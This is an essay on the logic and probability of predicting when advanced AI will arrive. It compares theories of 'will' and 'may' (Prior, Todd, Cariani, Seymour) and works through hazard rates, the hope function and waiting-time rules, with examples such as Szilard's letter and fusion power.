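Suppose someone assigns a degree of possibility of 0.3 to arrival in 2027 or 2028, 0.5 to arrival in 2029 or 2030, and 1 to arrival in 2040. Then "by 2030" has degree 0.5, the highest for any year up to 2030, and "some day" has degree 1. Probabilities for separate years would add up instead. Ten more forecasters naming 2029 would not change these degrees of possibility, which is the result Katzav wants for models that share the same faults.

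The theory also measures how certain the evidence makes an outcome, as 1 minus the degree of possibility that it won't happen. If "advanced AI never arrives" has degree 0.4, then "advanced AI will arrive some day" is certain only to degree 0.6, even though its degree of possibility is 1. Only evidence against "never" can raise that 0.6, not more evidence that advanced AI is possible.

### Katzav's test

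Katzav calls an event possible if and only if it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic circumstances and laws or mechanisms in the relevant domain, and nobody knows that it won't happen. To show that an event is possible in this sense, one has to show that something like those circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about.

This test is stricter than accepting whatever nobody has ruled out. The Minecraft story fails it, because nothing like the way computers work could produce that story. But the test is less strict than Betz's definition, which requires consistency with everything known. Katzav thinks Betz's requirement would stall scientific advice, since even the most thorough study can check a prediction against only part of what is known.

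Katzav's main example is that carbon dioxide emissions may be delaying the next ice age. There has been good evidence for taking this possibility seriously since the early 1990s. Katzav argues that earlier models were so crude that it would have been unwise to take seriously any particular length of delay, such as 20,000 years. Scientists did not accept that a delay was possible until models that roughly represented the climate's structure began to produce one. Katzav (2023) adds in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* that climate scientists do not generally call it possible that the present warm period will end within a given timespan just because they have some evidence that it will.

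### Evidence that advanced AI may arrive some day

Human brains do intellectual work, and evolution produced them without a plan. Unless minds depend on something outside physics, no law of nature prevents matter from doing this work.

The existence of brains does not show that people can build advanced AI. Computers may be unable to do what brains do, or people may never work out how to make them do it. Betz warns against confusing what is possible with what someone can bring about. For example, it is possible that our galaxy contains an even number of Sun-like stars, but nobody can bring that about.

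Measured progress is evidence about what people can build. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI systems did it in July 2025, and the best models can now do much harder mathematics. This doesn't prove that machines can do most other intellectual work, but it removes one candidate for something they could never do.

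The absence of a known barrier to advanced AI is stronger evidence that it may arrive if people have searched hard for one. Determined critics have proposed barriers for decades, and AI has overcome several of them, sometimes before the critics noticed. For example, in May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that scientists had no hard evidence that current technology could recognize irony, but models had often been able to do so since at least late 2024.

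"Advanced AI may arrive some day" therefore passes easily under modal falsificationism. It also passes Katzav's test, since brains show that a suitable mechanism exists, and current training methods have already produced much of the required ability. Modal inductivism is the hardest to satisfy, because it requires someone to show that nothing known rules out advanced AI. Brains and existing machines come close to proving this. A much stricter rule would have rejected most inventions as possibilities until they worked.

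### Evidence against

A result showing that advanced AI is impossible would refute the claim that it may arrive some day, as the conservation of energy refuted the claim that someone might build a perpetual-motion machine. The result would have to apply to machines but not to brains, or it would prove that people can't do intellectual work either. It would also have to rule out a large share of intellectual work, because advanced AI only has to match people across most of it. A proof that no machine could write a great novel, for example, would not refute the claim.

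Refuting every known way to build advanced AI would not prove that it is impossible. Betz makes a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and its safety group replied that no consistent physical theory allowed this. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he notes that the argument covers only theories someone has thought of. Likewise, showing that today's language models can never become advanced AI would not rule out other ways of building it.

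Running out of training text, computer chips or electricity would be strong evidence against advanced AI arriving early, but weak evidence against it ever arriving. People learn to think from far less text than a language model trains on, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so a shortage of text or electricity could not block every method of building advanced AI.

### Why a deadline needs evidence about rates

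Suppose that ability could be measured in points and that AI was 40 points short of advanced AI at the end of 2026. To arrive by the end of 2030, advanced AI would need an average gain of at least 10 points a year. At 5 points a year it would arrive at the end of 2034, and at 1 point a year at the end of 2066. It arrives "some day" in all three cases, so someone who knows nothing about the rate can still have grounds for the undated claim.

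AI could keep improving forever without ever becoming advanced. If it gained 10 points in the first year and half as much each year as the year before, its total gain would approach 20 points but never reach it. If advanced AI required a gain of 20 points or more, it would never arrive. Endless progress therefore isn't enough to show that advanced AI will arrive some day. To say that it may arrive some day, it is enough that people can't rule out every course of progress that leads to it.

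The claim that advanced AI may arrive by 2030 depends on the fastest rate of progress consistent with the evidence, not the most likely rate. A forecaster who expects advanced AI in 2045 can therefore accept it. To deny it, she needs an upper bound on the speed of progress, like the upper bound on warming that climate scientists couldn't find. Tomorrow afternoon is easy to exclude, because nobody could train and test a new leading model by then. A bound tight enough to exclude the next four years would be much harder to establish.

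| Standard | "May arrive some day" | "May arrive by 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Modal inductivism | yes, if brains and existing machines are enough to show it | only if someone shows that fast enough progress is consistent with what is known |
| Modal falsificationism | yes | yes, until someone establishes a speed limit that excludes it |
| Katzav's test | yes | yes, if something like today's methods and conditions could close the gap in four years |

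Extending a line on a chart of test scores is a weak way to meet Katzav's condition for 2030. It resembles the crude early models of the ice ages, because it represents none of the causes of progress. Models that include computing power, research staff and AI's contribution to AI research are better, though nobody knows how closely they match reality.

Even so, the condition is probably met. Lifland and colleagues' conditional forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could be wrong by a year or two, and arrival by 2030 would still be possible. The support comes from the measured trends behind the forecast, which are evidence about rates. The forecasters' expertise isn't enough by itself. Betz uses the term "guru fallacy" for deriving probabilities from experts' opinions without evidence that they are good at the particular question.

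### Szilard's letter

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. Their example on If Anyone Builds It is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions and wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have said in the letter that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

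The Szilard example shows that evidence for a technology can be separate from evidence about its date. Szilard understood that a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. He could not work out from this mechanism how long it would take to build the factories. One clear case is enough to show that the two kinds of evidence can be separate, even though the technology in this case succeeded.

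In a 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, Leo Szilard wrote that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certain to be possible in the near future, but that extremely powerful bombs were only conceivable and much less certain. His warning is a good model for the claim that advanced AI may arrive some day, but a poor one for the stronger claim that it is coming.

Hindsight matters more for the stronger claim that a technology is coming. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked, and the other examples on the page, including powered flight and ChatGPT, also arrived. To find out how reliable such claims are, someone would have to collect them from the time people made them and count how many came true.

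Fusion power would be on that list. The Sun shows that fusion works, researchers have made measurable progress for decades, and no known law of physics forbids a fusion power station, but none yet supplies electricity to the public. Fusion power may still arrive, so the prediction counts as pending, as does any undated prediction that hasn't come true. This is another source of bias, because a list of old undated predictions will contain many successes and very few failures.

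Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away. They are right, and the history of flight supports them. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. In Betz's terms, this puts the burden of proof on anyone who says there is plenty of time. But their advice to act soon, like the AI Futures Project's advice to prepare, depends on the claim that AI may come soon, and Szilard's example provides no evidence about rates.

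### Do missing dates protect hype?

Critics of AI hype object that leaving the date open or postponing it protects unfounded claims from being disproved. A company can say that advanced AI is coming, attract money and attention, and never have to admit a mistake. If it names a year and the year passes, it can name a later one.

A claim that something may happen can also be true but misleading. *Possibility*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, gives the example of telling people that it is possible to win the lottery. This isn't quite a lie, but it encourages them to expect something that almost certainly won't happen to them.

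The objection is a fair complaint about how people use undated claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are unfounded. Anyone can already examine the evidence from brains, existing machines and the search for barriers. Requiring a date wouldn't necessarily make speakers more honest, either, since Szilard, for example, would have had to invent one.

The objection is strongest when a speaker gives evidence for the undated claim and then asks for something that only a claim with a deadline could justify. A fund that must repay its investors within ten years gains nothing from advanced AI that arrives in 2090. If a company asks such a fund for money because advanced AI may arrive "some day", the fund should ask how fast the company's systems are improving, what they still can't do, and what would have to happen for them to do it within ten years.

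## Whether one can assert, bet on or be confident in an undecided future

For Peirceans, Todd and supervaluationists, "advanced AI will arrive by 2040" isn't true in 2026 if the matter is still undecided. Yet people assert such predictions, bet on them and give them probabilities such as 60%, and this often seems reasonable. Anyone who denies that these predictions are already true has to explain why it can be acceptable to assert something that isn't true, how anyone can know what will happen if knowledge requires truth, and how someone can be 60% confident of a claim she knows isn't true.

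Confidence is the hardest of the three problems. The best replies make confidence in a prediction depend on the possible histories in which it comes true, not on whether it is already true. On most theories, "Advanced AI may arrive some day" avoids all three problems because it can already be true in 2026. But a statement of probability can be too, so the openness of the future does not justify saying only "may".

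### Asserting what isn't true

Many philosophers accept a truth norm, which says that a person may assert something only if it is true, so on these views nobody may assert an undecided prediction. A forecaster who says in 2026 that advanced AI will arrive by 2040 breaks the norm, because histories 3 and 4 are still open. So does someone who says she will be on the 9:30 train, since there could be a strike.

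MacFarlane accepts this result. He thinks that if someone asks the traveler about a strike, she must take her statement back, insist that there won't be a strike, or explain that she meant something weaker, such as that she would very likely be on the train. Cariani objects that some predictions have better support than things people readily assert. He is happy to assert that the basketball player Stephen Curry was born in Ohio, but he is more confident that a crystal statuette would break if he dropped it from a tenth-floor balcony. The weaker meaning also doesn't fit how people respond. When a child says "I will have dinner tonight" and a parent answers "I hope so", the parent hopes that the child will have dinner, not that dinner is likely.

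Another response is to relax the norm. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that people may assert whatever it is reasonable for them to believe. But a reason to believe a prediction is a reason to believe that it is true. If only settled predictions are true, Cariani argues, a reason to believe a prediction is also a reason to believe that its outcome is settled, and few forecasters have reason to think that arrival by 2040 is already inevitable. Belnap and Green suggest instead that a speaker earns credit if the prediction comes true and discredit if it doesn't. This is a sensible way to judge predictions afterwards, but it leaves open whether the speaker should have made the prediction.

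Todd concedes that people assert undecided predictions all the time, and denies that his theory gives them much reason to stop. In *Précis of The Open Future*, a reply to critics of his book, he compares his position with that of Trenton Merricks, a philosopher who thinks that chairs don't exist. If Merricks is right, "there are five chairs in the room" is always false, but nobody would ask a speaker to retract it. Todd would have to prove that no brute fact about the future had made a successful forecaster's prediction true before he could demand that she retract it, and he admits that nobody can test this. This protects forecasters from complaints, but his theory still implies that nearly everyone who makes a prediction says something false.

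### Knowing what isn't true

Nobody claims to know that advanced AI will arrive by 2040, so skepticism about that prediction is easy to accept. But the argument also applies to "the world will still exist in five minutes", which we assume whenever we make a plan. Seymour gives an example from physics in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Betting*. It is possible, though extremely unlikely, that all the atoms in a room will suddenly move to its northwest corner. If that outcome is really open, then on these theories it isn't true that the atoms won't move there, so nobody knows that they won't.

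Seymour, who defends the open future, has two replies. If an event is already inevitable, the prediction that it will happen is true and people can know it. If it isn't inevitable, people who say it will happen are usually talking only about the reasonably probable futures, just as someone who looks into a fridge and says "there's no beer" isn't talking about all the beer in the world. Their claim about those futures can be true, and they can know it.

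This explains an odd conversation about lotteries. A woman buys a ticket and tells a friend, "I know I will lose." The friend asks why she bought it, and she admits she has a slight chance of winning. At first she was ignoring the few futures in which she wins, but the question made her consider them.

As an account of predictions, however, the restriction to probable futures is too lenient, because it counts some failed predictions as true. Cariani makes this objection to a similar theory, on which "it will rain" means that it rains in all the most likely futures. If an approaching storm misses the town, someone who predicted rain was wrong, but on that theory her prediction was true because it rained in the most likely futures. A forecaster whose deadline had passed without advanced AI could likewise claim to have been right about the probable futures. Seymour's proposal works better as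 an account of what people can safely rely on when they plan.

### Working through the 60%

Suppose, for illustration, that the four histories have chances of 25%, 35%, 20% and 20%. Advanced AI arrives by 2040 on histories 1 and 2, so the chance that it arrives by then is 60%. According to the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information about it, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. Such a person should therefore be 60% confident that advanced AI will arrive by 2040.

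The Peircean theory gives a different answer.

1. "Advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is false in 2026 whichever history unfolds, because histories 3 and 4 are open.
2. Her confidence in a claim should equal the total chance of the histories on which the claim is true. There are none, so her confidence should be 0.
3. "Advanced AI will not arrive by 2040" is also false whichever history unfolds, because histories 1 and 2 are open. Her confidence in that should be 0 too.
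4. "It is not the case that advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is true whichever history unfolds, so she should be certain of it.

Cariani calls this the zero-credence problem. When people hear that there is a 70% chance of rain, they automatically give the other 30% to "it won't rain" rather than giving both possibilities zero credence.

For a real forecaster the Peircean figure may be above zero, because she doesn't know which histories are open. If she thinks there is a 10% probability that arrival by 2040 is already inevitable, then on the Peircean view her confidence in the prediction should be 10%. That is a sensible answer if the question is whether arrival is already inevitable, but she was probably asking whether it will happen. If she is sure that the universe is deterministic, the problem disappears, because only one history is open and her 60% reflects her ignorance of which one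 it is.

Calling the prediction "neither true nor false" may not help. Todd points out that if a man thinks "the king of France is bald" is neither true nor false because he knows that France has no king, it would make no sense for him to be fairly confident that the king is bald. Todd also finds a tension in MacFarlane's position. If we are 90% confident in what a speaker said, we seem to think that she probably spoke the truth, and so probably obeyed the truth norm, but MacFarlane says that she broke it.

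Todd admits that the credence problem is "a terrible problem" for his view and that he doesn't know how to solve it. His main defense is that other views face the same problem. Suppose that Curley, who has a record of taking bribes, was never offered a particular one. If his choice would have been free and undetermined, Lewis's theory implies that "he would have taken the bribe" and "he would have refused it" are both false. Yet he would probably have taken it. Todd expects that whatever explains this "probably" will also explain the 60%. This defense is less reassuring because some philosophers disagree with Lewis and think, partly because of this problem, that one of the two claims about Curley must be true.

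Todd also accepts that if his theory is right, it makes no sense to wonder in 2026 whether advanced AI will arrive by 2040, because we already have the complete answer: it isn't the case that it will, and it isn't the case that it won't. Wondering becomes appropriate only once there is something to find out. If so, much of what forecasters do rests on a confusion, which is a serious drawback in a theory about one word, "will".

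### What a bet commits people to

Prior himself raised the problem about betting, even though it counts against the system he preferred. In his example, which Cariani quotes, Prior bets that the racehorse Phar Lap will win, and it does. The other party asks whether the victory was unpreventable when they made the bet, and Prior admits that it wasn't. The other party replies that what Prior said therefore wasn't true, and keeps the money. Prior says he would feel aggrieved.

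The natural reply is that a bet doesn't require anyone to have said something true when making it. Todd's account of betting doesn't require any undecided prediction to be true. Seymour adopts Belnap and Green's suggestion that a person who bets takes on consequences however things turn out. Suppose that in 2026 one colleague sells another a ticket that pays $1 if advanced AI has arrived by the end of 2040. They agree that the seller will pay if it has and keep the price of the ticket if it hasn't. In 2041 they check whether it arrived in time, and it doesn't matter whether the prediction was true in 2026. Seymour observes that if this did matter, people could win only by betting on what was already determined, and a bookmaker could avoid paying by disputing whether the outcome had been determined when the bet was made.

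This determines who gets paid but not what the ticket is worth. At a 60% chance, a fair price is 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if advanced AI has not arrived should sell for 40 cents. Someone who set prices by the Peircean calculation would think both tickets worthless and might sell one of each for a cent apiece. One of them is bound to pay out, so she would be certain to lose 98 cents.

Todd could avoid this loss by basing the ticket's price on its 60% chance of paying out rather than on his confidence that advanced AI "will" arrive. But then his confidence of 0 in the prediction would not affect his decisions, and he would use the 60% the way people ordinarily use confidence.

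### Cariani's answer: "will" picks out one history

In Cariani's selection semantics, "will" selects one open history. If the history under consideration is open, "will" selects that one. All four histories are open, so "will" always selects the history under consideration. The prediction is therefore true on histories 1 and 2, whose chances add up to 60%. "It won't arrive by 2040" is true on the other two, so its chance is 40%.

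Selection makes a difference in conditionals such as "if development stops, advanced AI will arrive some day". The "if" leaves only histories 3 and 4 to select from, so history 1 can no longer select itself. When history 1 is under consideration, "will" has to select one of those two, and the theory doesn't determine which. The simple calculation that gave 60% therefore doesn't extend to conditionals.

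Cariani responds to the assertion problem by claiming that exactly one of the open histories is the actual future, but it is indeterminate which, and no amount of knowledge would reveal it in 2026. He compares this with the view that one collection of molecules is the city of Chicago, though it is indeterminate which molecules belong to it. On this view of the future, the prediction is already true or false, but it is indeterminate which, so it is also indeterminate whether the forecaster obeyed the truth norm. If history 2 unfolds, it becomes determinate that she did.

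Something similar might answer the skeptic. Cariani suggests that a person could have such good evidence for a prediction that she would count as knowing it if it were true. While the prediction is indeterminate, whether she knows it would also be indeterminate. He notes that this notion of knowledge would need defending.

This is better than forbidding all predictions, but it gives forecasters little guidance. Under the truth norm alone, a prediction with a 1% chance of coming true has the same indeterminate status as one with a 99% chance, so a further norm about evidence has to explain why only the second is reasonable to assert. Todd objects to the theory's metaphysics, which implies that some ticket in a still undecided lottery is already the one that will win. Even if it is indeterminate which ticket that is, Todd wants to know where such facts could come from, if not from the present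 and the laws of nature.

### Iacona and Iaquinto's answer: false, but 60% credible

Iacona and Iaquinto (2023), in *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, keep the view that undecided predictions are false but give a different reason for it. Prior built "on every history" into the meaning of "will". Iacona and Iaquinto instead use the Ockhamist "will", which is evaluated on one history at a time, and define a sentence as true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, and false otherwise.

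The prediction is still false in 2026, because it fails on histories 3 and 4. But it is true on histories 1 and 2, so step 2 of the Peircean argument no longer gives zero. Iacona and Iaquinto define a sentence's credibility as the sum of the chances of the histories on which it holds, which here is 60%. "It will arrive by 2040 or it won't" is true because it holds on every history, although it was false in Prior's version.

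Falsehood behaves strangely on this theory. "Advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is false, but so is "it is not the case that advanced AI will arrive by 2040", because neither holds on every history. An "or" sentence can be true although both its parts are false. Iacona and Iaquinto acknowledge that their theory shares several problems with supervaluationism, including those about knowledge and about judging predictions in hindsight. The only difference is that predictions that are false on their theory are neither true nor false on supervaluationism. The assertion problem also remains under the truth norm. Iacona and Iaquinto aren't committed to the theory. They doubt that undecided predictions are all false, and argue only that anyone who thinks so should prefer their version to Prior's.

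| Theory | "It will arrive by 2040", in 2026 | "It is not the case that it will arrive by 2040" | Confidence in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirceans and Todd | false | true | 0 |
| Cariani | true or false, but indeterminate which | the opposite | 60% |
| Iacona and Iaquinto | false | false | 60% |

### The 60% as a fact about the present

Seymour keeps Prior's meaning of "will" but reinterprets the percentage. "There is a 70% chance that Seabiscuit will win" means that Seabiscuit wins in 70% of the possible futures. This is a claim about which futures are possible now, so it can be true before the race even though "Seabiscuit will win" is false. The two are consistent because a prediction that is false now can still become true. On this reading, "There is a 60% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2040" can be true in 2026, and people can assert it and know it.

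This works only if the possible futures have weights. Counting them would give 50% on the four-history tree, because advanced AI arrives by 2040 in two of the four histories. If there are infinitely many futures, counting gives no answer. Iacona and Iaquinto avoid this difficulty by summing chances.

But a forecaster's 60% usually combines what is undecided with what she doesn't know. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the chance is 90%, because progress is nearly unstoppable, or 30%, because some obstacle is harder than it looks. Her confidence should be the average, 60%, but she can't be claiming that the chance is 60%, because she is certain that it isn't. Todd concedes to MacFarlane that part of his treatment of probability was "too objective" and at best covered only one side of the matter.

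MacFarlane also objects to any theory that gives "will probably" a special meaning of its own. In "it's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow", a single "likely" covers a claim about the past and a claim about the future. The same is true of "it's likely that either a company has already built advanced AI in secret or it will arrive by 2040". If "likely" measures open histories, it doesn't fit the first half, which is already settled. The simplest explanation is that people have one kind of confidence and apply it to both the past and the future. Cariani's theory and Iacona and Iaquinto's fit this more easily, because in both, the prediction itself is true on some histories and false on others.

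### Why "may" has an easier time

"Advanced AI may arrive some day" is true in 2026 whichever history unfolds, so asserting it doesn't break the norm of asserting only what is true. Someone can know it if she has good evidence that a history with an arrival is open. She should be as confident of it as she is that the tree of open histories contains an arrival, which means 100% confident if she is sure that the tree is right.

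The exceptions are theories, such as Diodorus's, on which "may arrive" amounts to "will arrive". But on those theories predictions are already true or false, so the three problems don't arise for "will" either.

On the epistemic reading, "may" is even easier to assert. Von Fintel and Gillies, whose view Cariani discusses, think such claims are easy to make and easy to give up. They suggest that when it is unclear whose knowledge is relevant, a speaker can say "might" if the claim is true on at least one way of settling that question. Cariani refuses to extend this to "will", because if one favorable history were enough, people could flatly predict things that went against all the evidence.

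Using "may" makes the claim less informative. It rules out none of the four histories, only trees in which advanced AI arrives in no history, and it doesn't indicate how likely arrival is. If the combined chance of histories 1 to 3 fell from 80% to one in a million, the claim would still be true.

### Caution or evasion?

On some theories, an undecided future is a reason to avoid "will", but it isn't a reason to say only "may". A speaker could instead say "The chance of arrival by 2040 is about 60%", which, like the "may" claim, is about the present, but tells the listener far more. Only a lack of evidence about the chance could justify stopping at "may", and even then she might be able to give a range.

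One way to find out whether she really has nothing to add is to offer her the $1 ticket. If she wouldn't buy it for 10 cents or sell it for 90, she may well have no view about the chance, and "may" is an honest report. If she would happily pay 60 cents, she has an opinion that she isn't sharing. (Prices are only a rough guide. A dollar in 2041 is worth less than a dollar now, and someone who expects advanced AI to transform the economy may not care much about winning one.)

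Retreating halfway through a conversation is more suspicious. Suppose a chief executive tells investors that advanced AI will arrive by 2040. When one of them asks what would happen if governments banned it, she answers that it may arrive. If she is cautiously withdrawing her prediction, the investors should redo any calculation that relied on it. But she is being evasive if she claims that "may" was all she ever meant. An investor who had replied "I hope so" to her prediction would have been hoping that advanced AI would arrive by 2040, not merely that it might.

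## From a bare possibility to probabilities for each year

A forecaster who is willing to say more than "may" can form an arrival distribution by dividing her credence among the years in which advanced AI might arrive, with a share for "never". The shares must add up to 100%, so she can't raise one without lowering another. The illustrative chances of the four histories form such a distribution: 25% for 2028, 35% for 2035, 20% for 2060 and 20% for never.

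People easily forget to reserve some probability for "never", because a chart with years along the bottom has no place for it. Leaving it out amounts to claiming that advanced AI is certain to arrive. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) reserved 10% in the central estimate and 20% in the lowest one for the possibility that AGI is impossible, where AGI means software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. The probability of "never" should be at least as high as the probability of "impossible", since people might also fail to build something possible.

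The hazard for a year is the probability that advanced AI arrives in that year if it hasn't arrived earlier. In the example, the hazard for 2028 is 25%. If 2028 passes without an arrival, 75 of the original 100 points remain, and 35 of them belong to 2035, so the hazard for 2035 is 35/75, or about 47%. The hazard for 2060 is 20/40, or 50%, although the forecaster gave that year only 20% at the start.

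Hazards also give the chance of arrival by any deadline. To get through n years without advanced AI, the world must get through the first year without it, then the second, and so on. If the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of no arrival in the first year is 1 − h₁, the chance of none in the second, given none in the first, is 1 − h₂, and multiplying these gives the chance of none at all. So:

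> chance of arrival by year n = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

For the four histories, the hazard is zero in every year except 2028, 2035 and 2060, and the chance of arrival by 2060 is 1 − 0.75 × 0.533 × 0.5, or 80%.

### Possible every year, but not certain

If advanced AI has some chance of arriving every year, and that chance stays the same, it must arrive eventually. With a hazard of 3% a year, the chance of arrival is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, within 50 years and about 95% within 100, and it approaches 100% over longer periods.

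But suppose the hazard is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. It never reaches zero, so in every year it is true that advanced AI may arrive the year after. The chance of getting through the first n years without it is

> 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × (3·5)/(4·4) × …

Nearly all the factors cancel, leaving (n + 2)/(2n + 2) as the chance that advanced AI does not arrive within n years. The chance of arrival is therefore 25% within one year, 45% within ten and 49.5% within a hundred. It approaches 50% but never reaches it, so the chance that advanced AI never arrives is exactly 50%.

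As long as no single hazard is 100%, eventual arrival has a probability of 100% if and only if the hazards add up to infinity. A constant hazard of 3% a year adds up to infinity, but hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64.

Hazards could fall like this if researchers try the most promising approaches first and have fewer and fewer left to try. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) analyzes an economic model in which a researcher chooses which of several projects to fund in each period, and at most one of the projects can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best strategy is never to give up before finding the innovation, yet there is a positive probability that the search goes on forever. So success isn't certain even if companies never stop trying.

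### When small chances don't count

If "may" means only that the probability is above zero, then advanced AI may arrive some day if and only if there is some year in which it may arrive. Some philosophers and linguists require a higher probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* describes a definition on which something is possible for a person if its probability, given what she knows, is at least some threshold. Under this definition, we need not say that a butler might be innocent when fingerprints, powder burns, witnesses and surveillance footage all show that he did it.

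Suppose the threshold for "may" is a 1% chance, and a forecaster gives advanced AI a 0.9% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years and a 10% chance of arriving later or never. Then there is no year in the century in which advanced AI "may" arrive, even though the forecaster gives it a 90% chance of arriving within the century.

Lotteries have the same structure. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013) uses one with a million participants, in which it is likely that somebody will win but not that any particular person will. With dates, the result also depends on how finely one divides time. The same forecaster gives each decade 9%, so advanced AI may arrive in the 2040s but not in any particular year of the 2040s. Waiting alone also changes the result. After 12 years without an arrival, each of the remaining 88 years has a probability of 0.9/89.2, or just over 1%, so they all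 become possible at once.

The threshold also conflicts with how people use "or". Santorio and Romoli (2017) note in *Probability and implicatures* that someone who hears that A or B is possible normally infers that both A and B are possible. "It's possible that advanced AI will arrive in 2031 or 2032" therefore suggests that each year is possible. The two years' combined probability of 1.8% is high enough to count as possible under the threshold, but neither year's own probability is.

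Rudin gives another argument against the threshold in *Deriving a Variable-Strength Might*. When someone says that Paul might come to the party, it is fine to reply, "Yeah, he might, but it's extremely unlikely." It is bizarre to reply that it's wrong to say he might come because his coming, though not impossible, is so unlikely. If "might" required more than a minimal probability, the second reply should make sense. Rudin thinks "might" literally means only "has a probability above zero", and that listeners hear more because they assume nobody would mention a chance too small to matter.

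The linguist Dan Lassiter pointed out an example that is awkward for Rudin, in which a website's writer says that because bats fly so well, "it's just not true that a bat might get tangled in your hair". Rudin answers that the writer is rejecting what people usually convey by "might". Del Pinal (2021), in *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals*, instead proposes that "might" means a probability above zero, assuming that things go normally. Bats normally don't fly into people, so under that assumption the probability is zero. On this account, too, if advanced AI may arrive some day, there must be some year in which it may arrive, provided that the speaker keeps the same assumptions about what is normal.

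So the threshold is probably not part of what "may" means, but it can still mislead people. A forecaster who dismisses 2031, then 2032, then each later year as too unlikely to mention could be right every time. A listener who combines those answers will conclude that advanced AI isn't coming this century, even though the forecaster is 90% confident that it is.

### What waiting teaches

Suppose someone assigns a 40% probability to advanced AI never arriving and spreads the other 60% evenly over the next 30 years, at 2% per year. If 15 years pass without an arrival, the person must drop the 30 points assigned to those years. Of the remaining 70 points, 30 are for the next 15 years and 40 are for "never", so the probability that advanced AI will arrive has fallen from 60% to 30/70, or about 43%.

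| Years passed without arrival | Chance that it will still arrive | Chance that it arrives in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 43% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 25 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 29 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

As years pass without advanced AI, the chance that it arrives at all falls, while the chance that it arrives next year rises. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, found that people are bad at judging these changes. In one of their problems, a tourist is waiting for a bus that has a 60% chance of still running. If it is running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If it has not come by 11:45, the chance that it will come is 3/7, or about 43%. The researchers gave 61 students this problem and another about searching a desk for a letter. Only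 12 saw both that the overall chance falls and that the chance of immediate success rises, and none gave a full set of correct numbers.

Students commonly made two mistakes. Some kept the overall chance fixed, like the one who wrote, "I think there is still a 60% chance that a bus will come." Others kept the chance per interval fixed and subtracted 10 percentage points from the overall chance after each interval. Applied to AI, the first mistake would leave someone as confident after 15 years without advanced AI as at the start, and the second would lower their estimate to 30% instead of 43%.

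One student who got the numbers right treated "somewhere else" as extra places to look. The same method works for dates. Dividing "never" into 20 imaginary years of 2% each gives 50 equally likely slots in total. After 15 years without advanced AI, 35 slots are left, and 15 of them are real years.

A LessWrong post, *Hope function*, applies the same reasoning to checking every year whether anyone has created AI, and argues that it answers a common way of scoffing at old technological forecasts. The reasoning shows that someone can, without contradiction, become more alert to an arrival next year while losing confidence that it will ever come. But the rising chance for next year depends on the fixed 30-year window. If the 60% instead goes to a world in which the hazard stays at 3% a year indefinitely, then after 15 years without an arrival the overall chance is about 49%, and the chance for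 next year has fallen from 1.8% to 1.5%. Whether waiting should make people more alert depends on whether they have a reason to expect an arrival within a limited period.

### Always twenty years away

Skeptics joke that advanced AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. A forecaster can say this every year without contradicting herself. If the annual hazard is constant at about 3.4%, the chance of no arrival in 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so her median is 20 years away. After 20 years without an arrival, her median is still 20 years away because the hazard has not changed. *The Modelling of Random Phenomena* makes the same point about a production line: if each item has the same known chance of being defective, a long run of good items does not change the chance that the next one is defective.

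This works only if she is sure of the hazard. A 3.4% hazard gives only a one-in-eight chance of 60 years without an arrival, so most people would be less sure of it after those years. If she initially split her confidence equally between that hazard and "never", she should by then give the hazard a one-in-nine chance.

Someone who doesn't know the hazard should lower her estimate of it as years pass without the event. For an event that has never happened in T years of waiting, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend putting the chance of t more years without it at 1/(1 + t/T). This chance is one half when t = T, so the median further wait is as long as the wait so far. Their rule fixes a fault in Laplace's rule, which gives different answers depending on how one divides time into trials. After a decade without an earthquake, for example, Laplace's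 rule gives a 2/3 chance of another decade without one if each decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if each counts as ten.

The table compares three forecasters who all start with a median of 20 years. The first assumes a constant hazard of 3.4% a year. The second has already waited 20 years and uses Sevilla and Erdil's rule, which gives hazards of 1/21, 1/22, 1/23 and so on. The third is certain that advanced AI will arrive within 40 years and thinks each year is equally likely.

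| Median wait from then on, if it hasn't arrived | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Hazard falling as 1/k | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |
| Even spread over 40 years | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |

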